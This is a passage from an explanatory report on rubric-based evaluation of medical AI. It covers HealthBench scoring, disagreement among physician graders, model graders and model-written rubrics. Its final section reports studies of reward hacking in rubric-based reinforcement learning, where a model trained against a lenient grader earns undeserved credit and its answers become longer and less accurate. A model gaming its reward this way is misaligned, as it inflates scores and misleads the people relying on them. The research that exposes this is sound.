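| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Says that heartburn is the likeliest cause | −8 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 20/30 = 67% | 20/30 = 67% | −5/30 = −17% |

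Answer B could lead to the man's death, yet it gets the same score as the answer that might save him. The physician had already given the referral the highest possible weight. A 10-point penalty for advising him to wait would have reduced B's score to 33%, but she would have had to anticipate that mistake.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, calls this type of scoring compensatory, because points for one criterion can make up for missing another. The alternative is to require an answer to meet several criteria together. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on tasks in patients' electronic records, counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Under that rule, Answer B would fail, but so would Answer A, because it doesn't tell him not to drive. Making only the ambulance criterion compulsory would separate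 them, but a physician would have to decide for each case which omissions should make an answer fail.

The average over all conversations can hide failures in the same way. Only 482 of the 5,000 conversations (9.6%) are about emergency referrals. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health and found that models' average scores on them were within five percentage points of their overall scores. But of those 332, about 89 (26.8%) concerned postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) a suicidal crisis and 3 (0.9%) psychosis. A hospital that wants to know how a model talks to people with psychosis can learn almost nothing from three examples.

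### What rubrics add to claim checks

Every factual statement in Answer B could be true, so a claim checker would probably pass it despite the fatal advice. A rubric can at least lower its score, because the physician who wrote the rubric specified what the answer must do.

Inspect Evals gives the share of HealthBench criteria that address each quality of an answer.

| Quality | Share of criteria |
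|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Awareness of context | 16% |
| Communication | 8% |
| Following instructions | 4% |

Two thirds of the criteria concern something other than accuracy. The largest group deals with omissions. Physicians also use the weights to express priorities, so failing to mention an ambulance lowers the score more than using a technical term.

Sometimes the best reply is a question. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child and doesn't mention the child's weight, the reply should ask for it. That reply contains no claim for a claim checker to verify, but a physician can award points for it. In HealthBench, 594 conversations test whether a model detects missing information. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* also lists explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence and helping people understand when to seek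 care among its aims.

A low score doesn't always mean bad medicine, though. Physicians who answered HealthBench conversations without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals' summary of the original results. Those who had access to models from April 2025 scored 48%, and the models alone scored 49%. The unaided physicians probably scored low because many wrote short replies like Answer A, and a rubric with so many criteria for completeness favours a model that mentions everything.

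### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which tests models on health workers' own tasks and takes points off for long answers. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review written for clinicians, reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries helped build the benchmark. About half of the tasks are requests for advice on a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Most of the rest involve searching for medical evidence or doing paperwork, such as writing notes.

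Three or more physicians adjudicated each task in three phases. First, a physician held a conversation with the model, wrote a rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. A second physician then independently reviewed the task's realism and difficulty and the rubric's quality. In the final phase, physicians settled ambiguities and confirmed that the task was clinically accurate.

OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and deliberately included about 3.5 times as many difficult ones as a random selection would have. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to provoke mistakes. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean a model fails at 40% of ordinary clinical work.

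An answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so one of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points. In OpenAI's tests, a setting that made GPT-5.4 wordier added about 1,300 characters and raised the score by 3.9 points before the length penalty. The penalty for 1,300 extra characters is 3.8 points, which cancels almost all of that gain. The penalty doesn't depend on how much length the task needs, so a thorough hospital summary of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points even if every line is useful.

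For comparison, OpenAI had physicians with relevant specialist training write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet search but no AI. Their answers scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that runs on GPT-5.4. OpenMFM breaks the results down by type of task.

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
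| Advice on care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

The product did no better than the underlying model at advising on care. Its largest gain was in paperwork, where a rubric can require a particular format or section that a physician may not bother to include. On difficult tasks from ordinary clinical use, the product and the physicians were statistically tied.

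OpenAI published newer scores, adjusted for length, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1% |

OpenAI built the benchmark, supplied the grader (GPT-5.4) and ran Anthropic's models itself. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, point out that a company has a conflict of interest when it both sells models and provides the test. However, physicians judged difficulty by how OpenAI's own models performed, so the selection may favour tasks on which those models were weak, which would put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

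The small differences in the table don't establish a ranking. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points for their own system on the same 525 tasks, so the top three models could easily be tied. Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. In 115 tasks, the user sends a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. The standard test software passed on only the last message, so the system had to produce a table without knowing which diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that passing on the whole conversation raised their system's score by five to six points, about the gap between first and fourth place in OpenAI's table.

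### Yes-or-no questions in place of ratings

HealthBench marks each criterion as either met or not met. Many other medical evaluations use Likert scales, on which a rater might score an answer's use of the patient's data from 1 to 5. Two careful doctors can notice the same faults in an answer and still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

Researchers at Google replaced such scales with "precise Boolean rubrics", which break each broad rating into narrow yes-or-no questions (Metwally and McDuff, 2025, *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*). A rating for the use of patient data might become "Does the answer mention the patient's cholesterol?" and "Does it mention the patient's resting heart rate?" Raters agreed with one another significantly more when using these questions than when using the scales, as measured by intraclass correlation.

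The new lists were much longer, however, and took people too long to complete, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model read each question and answer and remove the irrelevant criteria. The shorter lists kept the higher agreement and cut evaluation time by more than half, which made them faster than the original scales.

Gemini's judgement of whether a criterion was relevant matched the majority view of three medical experts only 77% of the time. Metwally and McDuff consider this good enough because agreement between raters stayed high. But that agreement can't reveal a criterion that Gemini wrongly filtered out, since none of the raters would see it. Two raters can also agree that an answer mentions cholesterol even when its advice about cholesterol is wrong.

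Another test used the health data of 141 people with conditions such as diabetes. A model answered questions about each person twice, once with all the data and once without the most relevant measurements. An automated grader using the yes-or-no questions consistently gave the second answer a lower score, while the rating scales showed a smaller and less consistent difference. This test suits narrow questions particularly well, because if a criterion is whether an answer mentions a measurement, removing that measurement will almost certainly lower the score. A subtle error of judgement would be a harder test, and Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer distinctions of a rating scale are sometimes useful.

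The method saves time for the people who mark answers, but someone still has to write the narrow questions, and there are now more questions to write.

### The author, the date and the country

A physician who writes a criterion makes a judgement that her colleagues might not share. If an 82-year-old is considering major surgery, one physician might give a model's answer ten points for mentioning the option of not operating, while another might prefer to leave that for an in-person meeting. The model's developer sees only the resulting score, which measures how closely the answer follows the view of the physician who wrote the criterion.

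Medical guidance also changes after a rubric is written. In 2021 the American Heart Association stopped recommending clindamycin before dental work for heart patients who are allergic to penicillin. A rubric from 2020 could award points for suggesting clindamycin, and a model whose answer followed the new guidance would miss those points.

The right answer can also depend on the country. An American panel recommends that women begin breast screening at 40, while the British health service starts inviting them at around 50. HealthBench's largest theme, global health, has 1,097 conversations that test whether models adapt to local conditions. But *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China, so a hospital in Shanghai could not assume that the model with the best score gives the best advice under those guidelines.

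A rubric written for one conversation is also of little use for another. OpenAI can use the physicians' criteria to test any number of models on the same 5,000 conversations without consulting the physicians again, but none of the specific criteria will fit a new patient's question. Only general ones, such as the consensus criteria, can still apply. A citation checker, by contrast, works on any reference list without new instructions from an expert.

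### Expert opinion or clinical guidelines?

Medical societies and public agencies publish clinical guidelines after committees review the trials on a question. Mutisya and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), criticised HealthBench for relying on individual physicians' opinions instead of these guidelines. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, Mutisya and colleagues also suggested that relying on individual opinions may increase disagreement, and that guidelines with recorded versions could reduce it.

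*GAPS* (2025) similarly criticises HealthBench for choosing and weighting its criteria without stating the evidence for them or explaining why one should count for more than another, so different conversations may be graded by different standards. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. The link records the document's version and, where relevant, the patients and region it covers. The collection has three tiers, with current evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents at the top. If a guideline changes, the developer can find the criteria that depend on it, whereas OpenAI would have to search through its criteria for outdated ones.

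*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, gives a partial answer by comparing all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
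| The criterion isn't clinical, for example because it concerns formatting | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the 985 clinical criteria the physicians wrote, or 86% after allowing for mistakes.

That weakens the criticism but doesn't fully answer it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made the comparisons, with some manual checking, and a model searching for a supporting passage may accept one about different patients. The result also covers only HealthBench Professional, where at least three physicians handled each task. The 48,562 criteria in the original HealthBench might be supported less often. The objection to the weights also remains, because a passage that supports a criterion doesn't explain why that criterion is worth seven points rather than three.

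The guideline isn't necessarily right in the 28 conflicts, because guidelines describe typical patients. A stroke guideline might well recommend drug A for the 82-year-old in the earlier example, but a physician who knew she had only months to live would write a criterion against it. Much of the value of expert judgement lies in recognising such exceptions, which a rubric generated only from guidelines could miss.

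Guidelines may not reduce disagreement much either. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty came from medicine itself, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Clearer conversations would probably help more than better references. But these physicians were applying criteria that others had already agreed on, so the figures don't show how much they would have disagreed about what to put in the rubric.

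Following a guideline doesn't guarantee that the patient will do better, which is the concern behind *Position*. A rubric written before the flecainide trial could have given full marks for prescribing the drug after a heart attack.

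## Can a model apply or write the rubric in the experts' place?

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but GPT-4.1 marks the answers against them. Having a model write the criteria too could save more of the physicians' time. In tests so far, models have been better at marking answers than at writing rubrics, although the evidence on marking is weaker than it first looks.

### How closely graders match physicians

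OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had marked the same answers on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 over the verdicts "met" and "not met". Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians.

Macro F1 is a sensible measure because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", and a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five graders on 6,853 items and gives separate results for met and unmet criteria. A lenient grader does well on the met criteria but badly on the unmet ones, which matter more to a hospital because they show where an answer went wrong.

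Some later tests put model graders below physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, compared the two on only 52 of the original English cases. The model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a panel of five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on about 800 HealthBench items. The panel's macro F1 was 0.619 with OpenAI's official grading prompt and about 0.68 with a simpler one. The models ran at low reasoning settings and three of them were small, so a stronger set-up might do better. Han and Kim left out every item on which the physicians were tied, and nearly all HealthBench items have only two physicians' verdicts, so the panel's errors were mostly on items where the physicians agreed. Disagreement among physicians therefore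 can't explain all of those errors.

Han and Kim also had a model rewrite the criteria on which the five graders disagreed most. On a test of news summaries, the graders then agreed more with each other (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069), but not with the human experts. On HealthBench, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement. A developer who sees five graders agree therefore can't assume that doctors would agree with them.

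### Where physicians disagree

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Because so many verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their kappa is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disputes in all 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. They divided the variance, a measure of how much the verdicts vary between "met" and "not met", into three parts:

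- The physician accounts for 2.4%, because some physicians are stricter than others.
- The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet.
- Neither accounts for the remaining 81.8%.

Strict and lenient markers therefore account for little of the disagreement. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians were also no more likely to agree on cases in their own specialty, though the researchers had to infer specialty from the cases each physician had marked.

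The dispute rate implies that roughly three quarters of the 81.8% is disagreement between physicians, and the rest reflects real differences between answers. Verdicts would vary even if physicians agreed on every case, because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute all of the 81.8% to inconsistent judgement of individual cases.

Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. The choice of criterion accounts for only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Missing or ambiguous context had a clearer effect, raising the dispute rate from 13% to 28% (odds ratio 2.55). Uncertainty in medicine itself left the odds of a dispute essentially unchanged (odds ratio 1.01).

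Suppose a man asks whether to stop his blood thinner before having a tooth removed, but doesn't name the drug. One physician may assume warfarin and another apixaban, so they may mark the same advice differently. If he names the drug but the evidence on it is divided, both physicians can agree that a good answer should acknowledge this. Developers could avoid some disputes by writing fuller test questions, but missing context explains only about 3% of the variation.

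If software could identify the disputed cases in advance, physicians could mark those and a model could mark the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputes from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their predictor scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and another based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

Some physicians might also disagree with themselves. The HealthBench data can't show whether they do, because no physician marked the same case twice. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

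### Does equal agreement justify replacing physicians?

One test of whether a model can replace physicians as graders is whether it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. The less reliable the physicians are, the easier this test is to pass. Suppose each item has one right and one wrong verdict, and all graders make their mistakes independently. Two physicians who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of the items. A model that is right only 70% of the time will agree with either of them on 62%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy produces a six-point difference in agreement. If the physicians are right 65% of the time, a model ten points less accurate falls only three points short, which a small test could easily miss.

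Shared mistakes also count as successes when a model is scored on its agreement with experts. The advice on clindamycin before dental work changed in 2021. A physician who missed the change and a model trained mostly on older texts might both wrongly approve an answer that suggests the drug.

Comparisons can also favour the model in less obvious ways. *MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, uses a jury of models to rate open-ended answers. To validate the jury, 20 clinicians rated some of the same clinical notes and answers to patients' questions. Borgohain and Mariathas report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

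As in the VeriFact study, the jury's 0.47 and a clinician's 0.43 are measured against different standards. The 0.47 compares the jury's average with the clinicians' average, which is less noisy than the single opinions behind the 0.43. If all the clinicians' ratings are equally noisy, one clinician compared with the average of two colleagues would score about 0.50, a little better than the jury.

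The choice of human standard against which a grader is compared can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this research, mentions a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

When many physicians mark a large test, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a single grader can make the same mistake in every conversation. In *JHealthBench-L*, all the graders tested were stricter than the physicians' final agreed verdicts. This strictness does little harm if it lowers every model's score equally, but a grader may be harsher on one model's writing style than on another's.

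The best evidence for replacing physicians with models comes from a narrow task. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten language models voted on whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. The researchers compared the models' vote and a single physician's verdicts with the majority view of seven physicians. On one set of summaries, kappa was 0.81 for the models and 0.67 for the physician. On another, the models were only about two points ahead. This is a fairer comparison than MedHELM's, and it suggests a panel of models can do this job at least as well as one physician.

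A grader can check whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy just by reading it, but needs medical judgement to decide whether the treatment plan is safe. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model graders with clinicians, in which even the best grader matched the clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several graders helped little. The paper concludes that developers should validate a grader separately on each criterion, which requires experts to mark enough answers on every one.

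Even a grader that matched physicians perfectly would be limited by the rubric, so the quality of marking depends heavily on who writes it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into medical answers and left the rest unchanged. Clinical reviewers checked a sample from HealthBench, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubric scores often stayed the same, especially when the rubric's author could not have anticipated the error.

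### A vendor's test on 823 consultations

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for letting models write rubrics. It studies Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's record. Of the 823 test cases, 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were invented. Each case includes a transcript, the existing note and the patient's history.

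Twenty clinicians took part, and for each case two of them wrote rubrics independently. Each clinician first read the case material, compared three to five notes that versions of Hyperscribe had produced, and picked the best and the worst. She then wrote weighted criteria for a good note, typically about five. Clinicians could start with a blank page or edit a rubric already filled in from the case material. Editing the prefilled rubric may have made their rubrics more alike.

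A rubric counted only if it reproduced its author's ranking. A language model used it to score the best and worst notes three times each, and the lowest score for the best note had to exceed the highest score for the worst. For example, a rubric would pass if the best note scored 85, 88 and 90 and the worst scored 55, 60 and 84, but it would fail if that 84 were an 86.

Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics (53%) passed. Even when clinicians had already chosen the better note, they often couldn't write criteria that made a model choose it consistently. This was partly because the best and worst notes could be very similar, and one reviewer described having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Clinicians also found it hard to write criteria about patients' emotions, treatment plans and who had said what.

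Shah and colleagues selected 1,646 of the successful rubrics, two for each case. On these, the best note typically scored 83% higher than the worst. This gap is partly due to the selection, since rubrics that failed to separate the notes had already been excluded.

OpenAI's o3 then wrote one rubric for each case from the same material. Seven versions of Hyperscribe each wrote ten notes per case, and the researchers ranked the notes by their scores on each rubric. This table gives the median Kendall's tau between the rankings.

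| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and safeguards | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. More structured output | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper mix of models | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put 71% of pairs of notes in the same order. In the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics clearly agreed with each other more than with o3's. In the last three, they agreed with o3's at least as much as with each other.

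The median score rose from about 84% for the earlier notes to 95% for the later ones, and at least a quarter of the later notes got full marks. When scores are this close to the maximum, small differences decide the ranking, and two rubrics can easily disagree about them. On average, tau between clinicians' rubrics fell by about 0.12 from the first four versions to the last three, while tau between clinicians' rubrics and o3's rose by about 0.06. Roughly two thirds of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other.

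Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one per case, so apparently only the notes changed across the seven versions. Perhaps the later notes differed mainly in completeness and repetition, which both the clinicians' and o3's rubrics had to cover. The clinicians had also designed their criteria around a handful of notes, and may have targeted faults that later versions no longer had.

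These figures measure agreement between rubrics, not between clinicians, who did not rank the ten notes themselves. A language model applied all the rubrics, so any bias it had, such as scoring longer notes higher, would make the rankings more alike.

The clinicians' rubrics cost far more than o3's. The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project. Divided among the 3,108 accepted rubrics in the cost calculation (the figure given elsewhere is 3,060), that is 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. If all the hours count towards the 1,646 rubrics that the study used, each took 34 minutes and cost about $56. The o3 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

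The two prices don't cover the same work, though, because the researchers never tested whether o3's rubrics could reproduce a clinician's choice of best and worst note. Nearly half of the clinicians' own rubrics failed that test. To run it on o3's rubrics, a developer would need clinicians to read the case and compare the notes, which would add back part of the cost.

Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study. Four of the nine authors work for the company, and the other five served as clinician evaluators. The researchers disclose these ties and plan to release the data, so others may be able to check the results. They also recommend keeping some clinician-written rubrics as a standard for checking the model-written ones.

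### Tests that expose weak rubrics

Two other studies found that models write much worse rubrics than people do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. Human judges had found one answer in each pair better. For each request, people wrote two independent drafts of a rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined them. Models then tried to choose the better answer without a rubric, with one they wrote themselves, or with the human one.

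| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the models' own. Chen and colleagues give the average gain as 27% in their survey. Without a rubric, some models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

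Having a model write more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria per request and 85.3% with eight. A few well-chosen criteria from an expert may therefore help more than a long list from a model.

One request in the test is for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate. A similar rubric for a medical question could reward a model for calculating a child's dose without asking for the child's weight.

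Across five methods of generating rubrics, models reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable but less important to the human writers. But a bad rubric can lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe another benchmark on which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with simple model-written rubrics.

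Even with human-written rubrics, the best models still chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time. In one case, a model identified an answer as lacking the complete code that the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested rubric writing on HealthBench. They gave the conversations to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, which wrote criteria with points. Another model rated how similar each criterion was in meaning to the physicians' criteria, and the average was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. By a looser measure based on shared wording, Qwen3-14B missed 56% of the physicians' criteria.

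The model did better after seeing physicians' rubrics for similar questions. Similarity rose to 0.57, and the share of missed criteria fell to 41%. The model also repeated itself more. For example, it awarded points for advising a transfer to hospital and deducted points for failing to advise it, so the same advice counted twice.

Dhole and Agichtein then scored physicians' answers with both the physicians' rubrics and the model's. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.33 when the model wrote its rubrics without examples and up to 0.48 when it had similar examples. The answers averaged 37% under the physicians' rubrics and −4% under the rubrics the model wrote without examples.

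An example suggests why. A woman in labour at a small rural health post without surgical facilities asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria name specific dangers, such as the umbilical cord coming out before the baby. They also deduct points for recommending manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. The model's criteria are more general, and half of them deduct points for good behaviour. One takes off four points if the answer "does not downplay the urgency of complications". If the model's criteria were applied literally, an answer that did everything they describe would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero.

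A stronger model would be less likely to get the signs wrong, so the study probably underestimates what current models can do. The physicians' rubric is also flawed, because it gives seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour but takes off ten for recommending light pressure on the abdomen to stimulate contractions. Similarity to a physician's rubric is therefore an imperfect measure of quality.

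### Recording a decision and judging one

Ranking notes against a transcript is a different task from deciding what a good answer requires, which helps explain why these studies reached such different results. In the Hyperscribe study, the transcript contained most of what a rubric writer needed. If a doctor tells a patient to double her dose of a blood pressure drug, both a clinician and a model can see that the note should record the new dose. The researchers told o3 to judge only how faithfully a note recorded the consultation. Some agreement was also built in, because every rubric had to include the same two criteria, on completeness and repetition, and the typical clinician's rubric had only five criteria.

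In HealthBench, the patient's question doesn't contain the answer, so a physician who writes a rubric for the woman in labour has to know which complications are likely, what she could do about them and which advice would be dangerous. *RubricBench* likewise includes many requests whose most important requirement is unstated.

The studies also measured different things. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, two rubrics can rank ten notes in the same order for different reasons. If the best notes are more accurate and more complete, a rubric for accuracy and one for completeness may produce similar rankings. But they would give different scores to a complete note with the wrong dose.

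Models write better criteria when they have the relevant facts. Farrow and colleagues tested several kinds of rubric on pairs of correct and false medical answers. The most useful rubrics came from a model that had received the medical facts behind the correct answer, and 79% of their criteria concerned specific facts. On the hardest pairs, these rubrics scored 0.79 at telling correct answers from false ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Without the criteria that checked facts, the score fell to 0.66. A hospital might therefore have a model draft criteria from a clinical guideline, but an expert would still have to choose the guideline and decide whether it suited the patient.

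Suppose a doctor prescribes metformin for the woman with severe kidney disease, and Hyperscribe records the drug, the dose and the reason correctly. The note would get full marks under a rubric written from the transcript. To penalise the prescription itself, the rubric's author would have to notice that her kidney function makes metformin dangerous, even if nobody mentioned it during the consultation.

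## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

If a developer uses a rubric only to test a model, a marking error changes the model's score. Training on rubric scores makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a marking error then changes the model itself. This can lead to reward hacking, where the training score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

### From criteria to a reward

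Gunjal and colleagues described the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), and other groups proposed similar ones at about the same time. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours those with the highest reward. Each training step has four parts.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A model grader marks every criterion as met or not met for each answer.
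3. Software turns the verdicts into a weighted sum, much as in HealthBench. Some versions award points for avoiding faults instead of subtracting points for committing them.
4. Software compares each answer's score with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

For example, four answers might score 30%, 50%, 50% and 70%. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 14 points, so the best answer is 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Training reinforces it by that amount, even if a doctor would reject all four.

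The method needs far more marking than people could do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers per question and five passes through the set. That makes about a million answers, and marking each on roughly 26 criteria takes about 26 million verdicts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by software, so physicians didn't have to write the criteria either.

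### Errors that training amplifies

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the rise in a training score is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, separately on medicine and science, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models marked a sample of answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

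| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly awarded credit was undeserved, according to the panel. The rise was about the same for versions of the model with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

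Tests before training gave little warning of this. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited only 10%. In a separate comparison with medical experts, its macro F1 was 76.3, not far below the strong grader's 80.2. A developer could reasonably have chosen the cheaper grader based on those figures, which were measured on ordinary answers. Training then steadily produces more of the answers that the grader gets wrong.

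Training with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, still improved the model. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.6%. The developer would have done best to stop the weaker run less than halfway through, but could not have known this from GPT-4o-mini's scores, which kept rising.

The estimate that the strong grader was wrong about 15–21% of the new medical credit is less certain. The panel members matched medical experts about as well as the strong grader did (79.7 to 80.9, against 80.2), so some of the credit they rejected may have been deserved. The researchers also ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

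They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure. The examples in this table are invented, except for the last criterion, which comes from the study.

| Grader's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Tells the patient to stop the drug and see a doctor today" | Advice to stop the drug |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Warns that metformin is dangerous in severe kidney disease" | A remark that doctors check the kidneys before prescribing metformin |
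| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" | A remark that the blood changes during pregnancy |

Under the grading instructions, a criterion was unmet if any part of it was missing, so unclear instructions didn't cause the first mistake. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Rubric writers could prevent some of these mistakes by putting only one requirement in each criterion, although this would make the rubrics longer.

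### Longer answers with more mistakes

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model before training with the final model from the medical run that used the strong grader. When the panel of three models judged the answers with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

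| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers suggest this was because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A model can gain points under such a rubric by adding facts, warnings and headings, but each added fact could be wrong.

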